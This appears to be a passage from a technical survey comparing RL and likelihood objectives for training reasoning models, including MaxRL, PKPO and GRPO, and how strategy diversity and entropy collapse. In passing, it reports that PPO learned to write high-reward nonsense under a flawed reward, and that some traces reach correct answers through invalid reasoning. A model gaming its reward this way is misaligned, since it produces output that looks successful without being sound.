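Phan and colleagues also found a way to learn from the failed attempts. If z̃ is the new attempt and z′ is the trace in memory after the update, they estimate the gradient as

$$\hat g = \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z'\mid x) - b\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tilde z\mid x).$$

The second term is a control variate, a quantity that averages zero and reduces noise without changing the expected gradient. Here b is the success rate on the other questions in the batch. When the new attempt is correct, z′ and z̃ are the same trace, and the update is multiplied by 1 − b. When it is wrong, the update makes the stored trace more probable and the failed one less probable. The noise in the estimate approaches zero as the model approaches perfect accuracy.

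The experiments used PaLM 2-M, a 2023 Google model, and tuned only a block of numbers placed before the prompt, leaving the model's weights unchanged. GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems. The last column gives scores for the most common answer among 40 samples. All scores are percentages.

| Method | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K | GSM8K, majority of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 62.0 | 53.5 | 60.1 |
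| rejection sampling | 64.6 | 77.9 | 87.0 |
| TRICE without control variate | 67.8 | 72.8 | 81.5 |
| TRICE with control variate | 72.8 | 74.7 | 82.3 |

TRICE was clearly better on BIG-Bench Hard, and plain rejection sampling was better on GSM8K, although TRICE reached high training accuracy much sooner. TRICE found a correct trace for about 99% of the training questions on both benchmarks, while STaR found one for 92% on BIG-Bench Hard and 80% on GSM8K. These results measure accuracy, not how many strategies survived.

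The posterior also includes some traces that reach the correct answer through invalid reasoning. In one test question, loquats are the cheapest fruit at a stand and plums cost less than apples. The model trained with TRICE generated a trace in which apples cost less than loquats, which contradicts the question, but still chose the correct option. The objective counts a lucky guess as much as a valid argument. Phan and colleagues found such cases much more often on the mostly multiple-choice BIG-Bench Hard than on GSM8K, where a wrong method rarely produces the right number.

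### Training a sampler for the posterior

Another approach is to train a second model to sample directly from the posterior. *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) does this with a generative flow network (GFlowNet), a form of reinforcement learning that makes the probability of each output proportional to its reward. The reward for a trace is the probability that the pretrained model gives to the trace and the correct answer together. Dividing this reward by its sum over all traces gives the posterior, so a perfectly trained sampler would draw from the posterior exactly.

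For each pair of points where a trace could stop, the training loss is the squared difference between the log ratio of the two truncated traces' probabilities under the sampler and the log ratio of their rewards. The loss is zero everywhere when the sampler matches the target. It does not require samples from the target or the current sampler, so Hu and colleagues could also train on old traces and on traces drawn at other temperatures. The target is a fixed posterior because the pretrained model that supplies the reward does not change.

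A small experiment by Hu and colleagues shows how this differs from maximizing reward. They asked GPT-J for random integers from 0 to 100. Reinforcement learning with PPO, a standard algorithm, taught it to produce valid numbers but left their distribution heavily skewed, as expected when every valid number earns the same reward. GFlowNet training toward a uniform target reduced the KL divergence from 3.37 to about 0.0001. The researchers specified that target, whereas a posterior built from a skewed base model would preserve the skew.

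The gains in accuracy on reasoning tasks were large. For the arithmetic task, the training data were 50 worked demonstrations and 1,000 questions with answers only, all using sums of three or four numbers. On new four-number sums, the GFlowNet scored 75.4%, against 19.6% for supervised fine-tuning and 13.7% for PPO. On five-number sums, longer than any in training, the scores were 40.7%, 12.8% and 5.6%. Hu and colleagues credit the GFlowNet's advantage over PPO to matching the whole distribution. However, PPO's reward was the base model's own probability, which did not distinguish good reasoning from bad, and PPO learned to write high-reward nonsense. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about reinforcement learning with a reliable verifier.

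Fine-tuning the original model on traces from such a sampler completes one round of expectation-maximization, the classical algorithm for latent-variable models. The expectation step samples the hidden traces, and the maximization step fits the model to them. On a task of classifying sentences from movie reviews as subjective or objective, the sampler alone scored 71.4% with ten labelled examples, and the maximization step raised this to 75.2%. With twenty examples, the maximization step lowered the score from 81.1% to 78.7%. A second round would target the updated model's posterior instead of the original model's.

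### A proposal that knows the answer

Zhou and colleagues also train a second model, but they optimize a lower bound on the likelihood. Their proposal q(z|x,y) reads the question together with the correct answer and writes a trace connecting them. For any such proposal,

$$\log p_\theta(y\mid x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x,z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x,y)\,\|\,p_\theta(z\mid x)\big).$$

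The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound (ELBO). It is lower than the log-likelihood by KL(q(z|x,y)‖p_θ(z|x,y)), the divergence from the proposal to the posterior. Improving the proposal with the model held fixed means minimizing this divergence, which is a reverse KL, so a maximum-likelihood method can contain a mode-seeking step.

In the running example, a proposal that produces only A-traces has a reverse KL of 0.29 from the base model's posterior. The bound is then −0.92 − 0.29 = −1.20, which is the logarithm of 0.30, the base model's probability of solving the problem with A. Training the model on this proposal's traces increases A's share. Once the model uses only A, its posterior also contains only A, so the gap closes and the bound reaches its maximum of zero. The bound improves throughout this process, even though the model loses B and C.

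When the model is being trained, the KL term in the bound acts as a forward KL with the proposal as its target. The model learns to cover the traces the proposal generates, so the proposal determines which strategies the model keeps. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2026) raise a related problem in *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning*. The bound discourages the proposal from generating traces to which the model assigns low probability, but it does not make the proposal cover all the traces the model is likely to generate. At test time the model does not see the answer, and it may follow a reasoning path that the proposal never used. Wen and colleagues therefore sample some training traces with the answer visible and others without it, then reweight both toward an even mixture.

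Zhou and colleagues replaced the reverse KL in the proposal step with a forward KL because the proposal behaved badly in pilot runs when it trained on its own samples, not because they saw strategies disappear. They explain that a proposal that can see the answer may take shortcuts, such as copying the answer into the trace, without learning to reason toward it. They switched to traces from the reasoning model, which cannot see the answer, and weighted each trace by how often it led to a correct answer. This trains the proposal toward the posterior under the forward KL.

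The change of direction probably matters less here than the source of the traces, though none of the ablations in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* compares the two directions. Phan and colleagues had earlier tried reweighted wake-sleep, which also fits its proposal to the posterior in the forward direction, but with reweighted samples from the proposal itself. In some runs, the traces shrank until they were empty. In others, the proposal imitated the ordinary model until the last line and then inserted the correct answer. In one such run, the KL divergence between the proposal and the ordinary model was 0.61 over the reasoning and 42.5 over the final answer.

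For their main experiments, Zhou and colleagues used about 17,000 mathematics and programming problems, each with a long trace written by a stronger model. They fine-tuned one copy of the base model as an initial reasoner and another as the proposal, then drew eight traces per problem from the proposal. In theory, each trace's weight should include the ratio p_θ(z|x)/q(z|x,y), which would correct the proposal's proportions toward those of the posterior. This ratio is extremely noisy for traces thousands of tokens long, so they took its geometric mean per token. That stabilizes training but removes most of the correction. If a trace of 2,000 tokens is e^50 times less likely under the reasoner than under the proposal, its weight falls by only 2.5%. The final model's mix of strategies therefore depends heavily on the proposal's.

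Starting from Qwen3-4B-Base, the method averaged 55.7% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 51.4% for supervised fine-tuning on the original traces. The 8B model improved from 58.5% to 62.8%. When the initial reasoner wrote the extra traces without the answer as a hint, the 4B average dropped to 48.2%, below supervised fine-tuning alone.

Zhou and colleagues also plotted pass@k for up to 32 samples. Their method's lead over supervised fine-tuning grew with k on harder benchmarks, such as the difficult portion of the programming test LiveCodeBench, and shrank on easier and multiple-choice ones. We would hope to see a growing lead from a method that preserves rare solutions. But these models trained for one round on just two traces per problem, the original and the highest-weighted of the eight, so the curves don't test what happens when a model fits the whole posterior or when the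 posterior changes over repeated rounds.

A smaller ablation follows the stated objective more closely. With 1,000 problems and a 7B model, training on all eight weighted traces gave an average mathematics accuracy of 45.4%, compared with 43.7% for training on the best trace alone. Accuracy also tended to rise as the number of traces per problem increased from 1 to 32.

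## How do the two gradients differ?

For a single problem without a KL penalty, reward maximization raises the pass rate p, and marginal-likelihood training raises log p. The chain rule relates the two gradients:

$$\nabla_\theta \log p = \frac{1}{p}\,\nabla_\theta p.$$

Since 1/p is positive, both gradients point in the same direction, whatever the model's architecture. In the running example p is 0.40, so the likelihood gradient is 2.5 times as long, and multiplying the learning rate by 2.5 would turn a reward-maximization step into a likelihood step. When one model trains on many problems at once, each problem has its own factor 1/p, so the two combined gradients can point in different directions.

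### Three gradients on one problem

The simplest model of the running example has one adjustable number, a logit, for each of the four outcomes (A, B, C and failure). Exponentiating the logits and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives the probabilities. The derivative of the pass rate p with respect to the logit of outcome i is πᵢ(rᵢ − p), where πᵢ is the probability of outcome i and rᵢ is 1 for a correct strategy and 0 for failure. For A, this is 0.30 × (1 − 0.40) = 0.18.

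Fine-tuning on a fixed set of the base model's correct traces minimizes a third objective, the forward KL to the frozen filtered distribution. A gradient descent step on this objective changes each logit in proportion to its target probability minus its current probability.

| Direction of the first step | A | B | C | failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reward, ∇p | 0.18 | 0.048 | 0.012 | −0.24 |
| likelihood, ∇log p | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.03 | −0.60 |
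| forward KL to the frozen filtered distribution | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.03 | −0.60 |

The last two rows agree because training starts at the base model, whose posterior over traces is the filtered distribution.

A first step of size 1 along the likelihood gradient widens the difference between the logits of strategies A and B by 0.33, which raises the ratio of A to B from 3.75 to about 5.2. Even the likelihood objective, whose target ratio is 3.75, starts by moving the model away from that ratio. These are exact expected gradients, so sampling error doesn't cause the shift.

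After that, the frozen target and the likelihood objective produce different results. As A approaches its target share of 0.75, the frozen-target gradient stops raising A's logit, while B is still well below its target of 0.20. With steps of size 1, the ratio of A to B peaks at about 6.1 after three steps, falls to 4.6 after ten, and eventually returns to 3.75. The likelihood objective recomputes the posterior from the current model, so any drift becomes part of its target. Its ratio is 7.8 after three steps and 13.7 after ten, because each correct strategy's logit rises in proportion to the probability it already has.

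Reward maximization drifts in the same way, but more slowly. If the steps are small, it follows the same path as likelihood training, so the two have the same mix of A, B and C whenever they reach the same pass rate. Replacing the pass rate with its logarithm does not protect B or C on a single problem.

### One family of objectives

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several RLVR algorithms maximize the average of h(p) over problems, for some increasing function h. The gradient for each problem is then h′(p)∇p, so h′(p) is that problem's weight. Plain reward maximization has h(p) = p and a weight of 1. Averaging the gradient over only the correct samples gives an h close to log p. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards corresponds to h(p) = 2 arcsin √p when the groups of samples are large.

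Davis and Recht doubt that the choice of h matters much in principle. With one question, every h defines the same problem, and with many questions, a flexible enough model would reach p = 1 on all of them under any h. They compare the choice to that between log loss and hinge loss in classification, and see no reason to prefer any h to p itself. They also object to calling log p a likelihood when a question has several correct answers. That objection applies to programming tasks, where many programs pass the same tests, but hardly to a mathematics problem with a single numerical answer.

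The argument about the optimum is correct, but real runs stop long before the model solves every problem, and until then h determines which improvements count most. Raising one problem's pass rate from 0.01 to 0.02 increases expected reward by the same amount as raising another's from 0.90 to 0.91. The first improvement increases the log-likelihood by log 2, or 0.69, and the second by 0.011, so the improvement on the harder problem counts about 63 times as much under the likelihood objective.

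### Likelihood as a sum of pass@k terms

Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, connect this weighting to pass@k. They expand the logarithm in powers of the failure rate:

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k}, \qquad \nabla\log p = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k}\,\nabla\,\text{pass@}k = \big[1 + (1-p) + (1-p)^2 + \dots\big]\nabla p.$$

Plain reward maximization keeps only the first term in the brackets. In the running example, the terms 1, 0.6, 0.36 and so on add up to 2.5. For a problem with a pass rate of 0.01, each term is only 1% smaller than the one before, so the first 16 terms make up 15% of the total.

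Their method, MaxRL, estimates a truncated version of this sum. It draws N samples for a problem, of which K are correct, and compares with the standard policy-gradient estimator, REINFORCE, as follows:

$$\text{REINFORCE: } \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\,\nabla\log\pi(z_i) \qquad\qquad \text{MaxRL: } \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\,\nabla\log\pi(z_i).$$

MaxRL's only change is to divide by the number of successes, K. If K is zero, it makes no update. Otherwise, the correct samples are draws from the current posterior, so their average gradient has expected value ∇log p. The chance of at least one success in N samples is pass@N, so the overall expected gradient is pass@N × ∇log p, which equals the sum of the first N terms of the series. With four samples in the running example, the expected gradient is 87% of the likelihood gradient.

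More samples therefore bring MaxRL's objective closer to the likelihood, whereas in REINFORCE they only reduce noise. Davis and Recht had already derived the same finite-sample objective for rejection sampling that skips groups without a success. The version of MaxRL that Tajwar and colleagues run also subtracts the average gradient of all N samples to reduce noise. It skips this subtraction when every sample fails, so it follows the series only to order N − 1 instead of N.

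If one sample in a group of 16 is correct, plain RL with the group average as a baseline multiplies that sample's gradient by 0.94, GRPO by 3.9, and MaxRL by 15. If 15 are correct, the multipliers for the single wrong sample are −0.94, −3.9 and −1, respectively. GRPO therefore weights a rare failure as heavily as a rare success, while MaxRL gives a large weight only to the rare success.

The table gives the weights on ∇p for a hard problem and an easy one. It also includes direct training for pass@16.

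| Objective | Weight on ∇p | p = 0.01 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain RL | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, large groups | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 10.1 | 3.3 |
| MaxRL, 16 terms | (1 − (1 − p)^16)/p | 14.9 | 1.1 |
| MaxRL, 128 terms | (1 − (1 − p)^128)/p | 72.4 | 1.1 |
| likelihood | 1/p | 100 | 1.1 |
| pass@16 | 16(1 − p)^15 | 13.8 | about 10⁻¹⁴ |

GRPO's entries apply to an ideal case in which the algorithm knows each problem's true pass rate. For groups of 16, Davis and Recht's finite-sample formula gives weights of about 3.7 for the hard problem and 2.8 for the easy one, so GRPO barely favors the hard problem. With the same number of samples, the gap between GRPO and MaxRL is therefore larger than the large-group formulas imply.

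### What MaxRL changed in practice

Tajwar and colleagues first tested MaxRL on image classification, where they could compute the exact likelihood for comparison. They trained a ResNet-50 network from scratch on ImageNet, rewarding it when a sampled label was correct. With 1,024 or more samples per image, MaxRL came close to ordinary likelihood training, while REINFORCE learned almost nothing. An untrained network picks the right label among 1,000 about once in a thousand tries, so the likelihood gradient starts out about 1,000 times as large as REINFORCE's. The researchers tried learning rates up to 1.0, but that is only ten times the value they settled on, far too small an increase to make up the difference. REINFORCE may therefore have failed partly because its steps were too small.

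The maze experiment comes closer to reasoning because a maze can have several valid routes. A 3-million-parameter transformer learned to write out a path through 17-by-17-cell mazes drawn from a set of a million. After 9,000 steps, MaxRL with four samples per maze had a higher pass@k at every k than RLOO, a version of plain reward maximization, with 128. MaxRL with 16 samples also beat GRPO with 128. A 20,000-step run with smaller batches and 128 samples per maze compared more methods. A second experiment trained SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, a small language model, for up to 50 passes over the GSM8K word problems. The scores below are percentages, and PKPO here trains directly for pass@16.

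| Method | Mazes, pass@1 | Mazes, pass@256 | GSM8K, pass@1 | GSM8K, pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.6 | 43.0 | 29.3 | 48.8 |
| GRPO with entropy bonus | 47.2 | 54.0 | 31.1 | 51.6 |
| PKPO | 74.5 | 77.9 | 30.7 | 75.9 |
| MaxRL | 84.4 | 94.3 | 33.2 | 83.4 |

GRPO's maze scores hardly improve when the model gets 256 attempts at each maze instead of one, which means it solves almost every maze either nearly always or nearly never. On GSM8K, GRPO and RLOO likewise pushed the pass rates of training problems toward 0 or 1 during training, while MaxRL kept them spread out. MaxRL improved more slowly at first and overtook the others in pass@1 only after about 30 passes through the data.

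We would expect this from the weights. When problems share the same parameters, an objective that gives hard problems little weight can improve performance on easy problems while worsening it on hard ones. Once a hard problem's pass rate is so low that no sample succeeds, it stops contributing any gradient. Throughout these runs, MaxRL produced at least one correct sample for a larger share of the training problems.

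In the largest experiment, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base trained on about 50,000 mathematics problems for 1,000 steps, with 16 samples per problem and no KL penalty or entropy bonus. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four main benchmarks. In seven of the eight model-benchmark pairs, it also improved pass@k over both GRPO and the base model. GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many samples as MaxRL to reach the same coverage, assuming a perfect verifier picks out the correct ones.

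On the 30 AIME 2025 problems, with 4,096 attempts at each, the 4B model trained with MaxRL solved 27, while the GRPO model and the base model each solved 23. Three of the 27 were problems that neither of the other models solved, but the evidence for these is thin. The MaxRL model produced only 15 correct traces across the three problems, about one in 800 attempts, and some could be lucky guesses because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The traces were much less probable under the other two models than a comparison set of the base model's wrong answers, so they are unusual, but their reasoning may still be unsound.

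These results support MaxRL's weighting as a way to keep more problems solvable. They provide less evidence about its effect on strategies, because Tajwar and colleagues counted correct answers without sorting them by method.

Training on correct samples alone cannot explain MaxRL's behavior either, because RAFT++ lost entropy faster than GRPO, while the Qwen3 models kept more entropy with MaxRL than with GRPO. One difference between MaxRL and RAFT++ is MaxRL's baseline, which lets wrong samples affect the update. The MaxRL experiments measured the baseline's effect on gradient noise but not on entropy.

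### Training for pass@k directly

If pass@k is the goal, an alternative is to maximize it directly for one chosen k. Since pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, its gradient is k(1 − p)^(k−1)∇p. This objective belongs to the same family as the others, with a weight on ∇p that is close to k for very hard problems and almost zero for easy ones.

*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) introduces PKPO, which estimates this gradient from n samples for any k up to n. A correct sample receives a reward of k/n. A wrong sample receives k/n times the estimated chance that a group of k − 1 other samples contains a correct one. With n = 8 and k = 4, a correct sample receives 0.5. If it is the only correct one, each wrong sample receives 0.21. If five of the eight are correct, any four samples must include a correct one, so wrong samples also receive 0.5 and the rewards no longer favor correct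 samples.

Wrong samples can be rewarded because the expected gradient depends only on the difference between the rewards for correct and wrong samples. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) obtains the same expected gradient by reweighting REINFORCE. The two estimators differ in how they treat individual samples, especially wrong ones, and in how they reduce noise.

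In the experiments of Walder and Karkhanis on the MATH benchmark, training for a larger k improved pass@16 and cost some pass@1:

| Model | Trained for | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | pass@1 | 22.2 | 42.6 |
| Gemma2-9B | pass@8 | 20.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B | pass@1 | 51.2 | 56.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B | pass@8 | 48.6 | 61.9 |

For both models and each target k (1, 2, 4 and 8), the run trained for that k achieved the highest pass@k. Changing k during training can reportedly also improve both pass@1 and pass@k.

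Tajwar and colleagues found no such advantage from matching the training objective to the test. MaxRL scored higher on pass@16 than PKPO trained for pass@16, by 92.2% to 76.7% on mazes and by 60.3% to 53.6% on GSM8K. They suggest that combining many values of k makes better use of the training signal. Based on the table of weights, one reason may be that pass@16 training gives almost no weight to a problem once its pass rate is high, while MaxRL continues to raise that rate.

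PKPO's estimator may also be part of the reason. In *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) point out that the least noisy version of PKPO still gives every sample a multiplier of zero or more. They subtract a further baseline that makes the multipliers in each group average zero, without changing the expected gradient. In training with k = 2, this raised average pass@256 over PKPO by 5.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 2.4% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. GRPO remained competitive when k was very small. Comparing PKPO with MaxRL therefore means comparing their estimators as well as their objectives.

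Walder and Karkhanis present pass@k training as a way to value the diversity of a set of samples. With a binary verifier, though, its gradient in the running example still raises the logits of A, B and C in the ratio 0.18 to 0.048 to 0.012. Pass@k training can nevertheless slow the loss of strategies on a problem because its gradient on that problem shrinks early. At a pass rate of 0.9, pass@16 training has practically stopped, so A's lead over B grows little further.

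### Is the likelihood the right place to stop?

Weights can be steeper than 1/p. *RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) studies weights of the form p^(−γ), where γ = 0 gives plain reward maximization, γ = 1 gives the likelihood, and larger values favor hard problems even more. For each γ, it constructs an estimator that is unbiased for a truncated objective, as MaxRL is for γ = 1.

The estimator multiplies the average gradient of the correct samples by a factor that depends on how many samples are correct. When one sample in 16 is correct, the factor is 1/16 for γ = 0, 1 for γ = 1, and 8.5 for γ = 2. When γ is above 1, the value that corresponds to the likelihood, training therefore takes its largest steps when there are the fewest correct traces to learn from. Zheng shows that this adds noise, and that the best γ also depends on the evaluation metric and on how readily training changes each problem's pass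 rate. A hard problem whose pass rate barely changes can take up much of an update without improving the score.

*RL2ML* supports this with theory and stylized examples. The MaxRL experiments include one intermediate weight, proportional to 1/√p, which corresponds to γ = 0.5. It did worse than MaxRL on ImageNet, mazes and GSM8K, and at best matched it on the Qwen3-4B benchmarks. Zheng also warns that changing γ changes the size of the updates, so if objectives are compared at one learning rate, one can look better because its updates are larger. The maze and language-model experiments have this weakness, since each used the same learning rate for all methods.

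### A forward KL to the model's own posterior

The same algebra leads to a surprising description of reinforcement learning. Zhou and colleagues show that, for the reasoning trace, the gradient of binary-reward RL is

$$\nabla_\theta\, p = -\,p\;\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\bar p(z\mid x,\text{correct})\,\|\,p_\theta(z\mid x)\big),$$

where the bar means that the posterior is a copy of the current model's, held fixed while we take the gradient. This is their formula for rejection-sampling fine-tuning, with the current model in place of the reference model. For GRPO, the factor in front is √(p/(1 − p)) instead of p.

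Each step of reward maximization without a KL penalty therefore descends a forward KL, the supposedly mass-covering direction. This holds only locally, because the target changes whenever the model does. With the penalty, the full objective is also a reverse KL to the tilted distribution, which is fixed. This is consistent with the forward KL result, which describes individual steps rather than the whole objective.

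From these factors, Zhou and colleagues conclude that both plain RL and GRPO are biased toward easy questions. Tajwar and colleagues write that GRPO gives more weight to hard ones. Both are correct, because the first statement compares with the likelihood gradient and the second with plain RL. GRPO multiplies the likelihood gradient by 0.10 for a problem with a pass rate of 0.01 and by 3 for one with a pass rate of 0.9, so it favors the easy problem by a factor of 30. Plain RL multiplies it by 0.01 and 0.9, so it favors the easy problem by a factor of 90. Relative to plain RL, GRPO therefore favors the hard problem by a factor of three.

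In absolute terms, GRPO pushes hardest on problems of medium difficulty. In the model with one logit per outcome, the push against the failure logit is p(1 − p) for plain RL, √(p(1 − p)) for GRPO, and 1 − p for the likelihood:

| Pass rate | plain RL | GRPO | likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Tajwar and colleagues measured a similar pattern in their ImageNet experiment. GRPO's gradients were largest for images with pass rates near 0.5 and very small for the hardest images, while the gradients of MaxRL and exact likelihood training were largest for the hardest images. GRPO also gives very easy problems more weight than the likelihood does. Tajwar and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that this contributes to falling pass@k when a dataset contains many very easy problems.

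## Why does entropy fall and one strategy take over during reinforcement learning?

A's lead over B and C grows even with exact expected gradients. Training runs estimate the gradient from a handful of samples per problem, so chance adds to the drift toward one strategy.

Suppose GRPO trains the running example with 16 samples per update. GRPO standardizes rewards within each group, and the resulting values, called advantages, sum to zero. So in a model with one logit per outcome, each logit changes by the product of the step size, the number of samples with that outcome, and their advantage.

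The first batch should contain about five traces that use A, one that uses B, none that use C, and ten that fail. The advantage is then 1.29 for a correct sample and −0.77 for a wrong one. With a step size of 0.1, A's logit rises by 0.65, B's rises by 0.13, C's does not change, and the failure logit falls by 0.77. The rest of the table repeats this calculation, with the expected counts rounded each time.

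| Update | Samples (A / B / C / wrong) | A | B | C | wrong | entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | | 0.300 | 0.080 | 0.020 | 0.600 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 5 / 1 / 0 / 10 | 0.596 | 0.095 | 0.021 | 0.288 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 10 / 1 / 0 / 5 | 0.818 | 0.071 | 0.015 | 0.096 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 13 / 1 / 0 / 2 | 0.902 | 0.050 | 0.010 | 0.038 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 14 / 1 / 0 / 1 | 0.937 | 0.037 | 0.007 | 0.019 | 0.29 |

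Every update reinforces a correct B trace, but B loses probability from the second update on because A is reinforced 10 to 14 times as often. The ratio of A to B rises from 3.75 to 25. Entropy ends at 0.29, well below the 0.69 of the filtered distribution, so removing wrong answers explains only part of the fall.

These steps are far larger than those used in real training, but small steps give the same result. With exact expected gradients, the model reaches a pass rate of 0.99 with A at 0.955, B at 0.029 and C at 0.006, and A's share keeps rising toward 1.

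### Reinforcement in proportion to frequency

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, state this mechanism as a theorem. For two correct strategies with probabilities π₁ and π₂, the expected change in the logarithm of their ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta\log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2}\right] = \eta\,A^{+}K\,(\pi_1 - \pi_2),$$

where η is the step size, A⁺ the advantage of a correct sample and K the number of samples. The more common strategy gains, although both earn the same reward. Lochab and colleagues add that the gap widens at an accelerating rate. That would be true if A⁺ stayed constant, but GRPO's A⁺ shrinks as the pass rate rises. In the table, the log ratio of A to B grows by 0.52, 0.61, 0.45 and 0.34.

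They also tested the mechanism on a softmax policy with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct. When the correct outputs started with probabilities in the ratio 4:2:1, the most probable one took over in all five runs. After 300 steps, almost all the probability was on correct outputs, but the entropy among them was about 16% of its maximum.

The theorem depends on how the algorithm turns advantages into logit changes. Natural policy gradient, a method that corrects for the current shape of the distribution, raises every correct strategy's logit by the same amount, however often the strategy appears. A, B and C would then keep their ratios, and training would end at the filtered distribution, the end point that Shenfeld and colleagues derived under their own conditions. The drift therefore comes from the update rule, since the objective scores all fully correct policies equally when β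 = 0. Language models share their weights across all contexts and train with adaptive optimizers, so neither idealized rule describes their training exactly, and measurements are needed to tell whether they show the drift.

In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) measured how GRPO changes the probability of correct proofs, using the proof checker Lean as the verifier. They trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT on about 9,600 theorems, drawing 32 proofs for each. For the first 800 theorems, they ranked the proofs by probability under the initial model and checked which correct ones had become more probable by the end of training. GRPO was much more likely to have raised the probability of common correct proofs than of rare ones, and it almost never raised the probability of the rarest.

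He and colleagues call this rank bias. They point out that GRPO's loss rewards the same relative increase in probability equally for every correct sample, and they suspect that the optimizer causes the bias. That explanation fits the contrast between the two update rules above. However, they rank individual proofs, and a rare proof can be an unusual wording of a common idea.

### Strategies that the model never samples

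C has a probability of 0.02, so the chance that 16 samples all miss it is 0.98¹⁶, or about 72%. With eight samples, the chance of missing it is 85%. The model would need 149 samples to have a 95% chance of producing C at least once. By the end of the table, C's probability has fallen to 0.007, and the chance of missing it in 16 samples has risen to 89%.

In the first row of the table, the batch misses C, but C's probability rises slightly because the update takes so much probability from failures that the probability of every other outcome rises. This contradicts Lochab and colleagues' claim that a correct strategy loses probability whenever the batch misses it. C's share of the correct traces still falls from 5% to 2.9%, and once few failures remain, a falling share means a falling probability.

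If the first batch had contained one C trace in place of a failure, C's share would still have fallen, to 3.5%, since A would have had five reinforcements. The expected drift therefore occurs even without missed samples, but missing a strategy makes the outcome depend on chance and slows recovery. When a strategy's probability times the number of samples is small, that product is roughly the chance of drawing the strategy at least once. Lochab and colleagues call the loss irreversible when the probability is this low, which is true in practice for a short run, though a softmax probability never reaches zero.

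Chance is enough to start the process. Lochab and colleagues repeated their small experiment with three equally probable correct outputs. Exact expected gradients would have kept the probabilities equal, but one output took over in each of the five runs. The first output took over in three runs, and each of the others did in one.

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* that correct traces can lose probability because they weren't sampled, even with a KL penalty and perfect optimization. In their model, training draws traces once from the base model and gives a reward of zero to every correct trace it didn't draw, so the optimum treats those traces as wrong. They call this selection bias, since common correct traces are more likely to be sampled. In the running example with β = 0.1, if the sample included A and B but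 not C, C's probability would fall from 0.02 to about two in a million.

Gai and colleagues also prove that if training has access to every correct trace, each one gains probability in proportion to the probability it already had. They call this reinforcement bias. The result describes the tilted distribution, which preserves the ratios between correct traces, though they treat it as a cause of sharpening. Only their other bias, selection bias, removes strategies.

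Larger groups of samples would reduce the number of misses, but *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that larger batches and groups had only a minor effect on entropy. We would expect this result if entropy falls mainly because of drift in the expected update, since more samples estimate that drift more accurately but do not remove it.

The process slows down as a problem becomes easy, because GRPO makes no update when every sample is correct. Methods that don't subtract a group average keep updating. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs with eight samples per problem. Problems that the model solved in seven or eight of its eight attempts grew from 16% to 64% of the training weight. After the fifth epoch, success on training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, while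 accuracy on held-out problems stayed near 72%. They infer that the later updates mostly concentrated probability on fewer correct traces. The accuracy figures fit this explanation, but they would look the same if the model had memorized training problems.

### The covariance account of entropy

The best-known explanation of entropy collapse works with tokens instead of strategies. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derive how much one small update changes the entropy of the next-token choice after a text s. For a model with a separate logit for every token in every context, trained by plain policy gradient, the change is approximately

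$$\Delta H(s) \approx -\,\eta\;\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\big(\log\pi(a\mid s),\;\pi(a\mid s)\,A(s,a)\big),$$

where A(s,a) is the advantage of token a. Entropy falls when likely tokens tend to have high advantages and unlikely ones low advantages. It rises when a rare token has a high advantage or a common one has a low advantage. For natural policy gradient, the second term in the covariance is just A(s,a).

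The covariance takes both signs in the running example, if we treat each outcome as a token and use the reward minus the pass rate as its advantage. It starts at −0.084 because the most probable outcome is failure, so entropy rises. After the first update, A is the most probable outcome and the covariance is +0.059, so entropy begins to fall.

Cui and colleagues checked the formula by training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, treating each whole response as a single action. The covariance and the drop in entropy followed similar curves. Both were large early in training, and the covariance stayed positive throughout. The covariance was higher on easy problems, where the responses the model favors are more often correct.

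Across 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, entropy fell steeply at the start of training and accuracy rose with it. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. The two quantities fit a simple curve,

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b,$$

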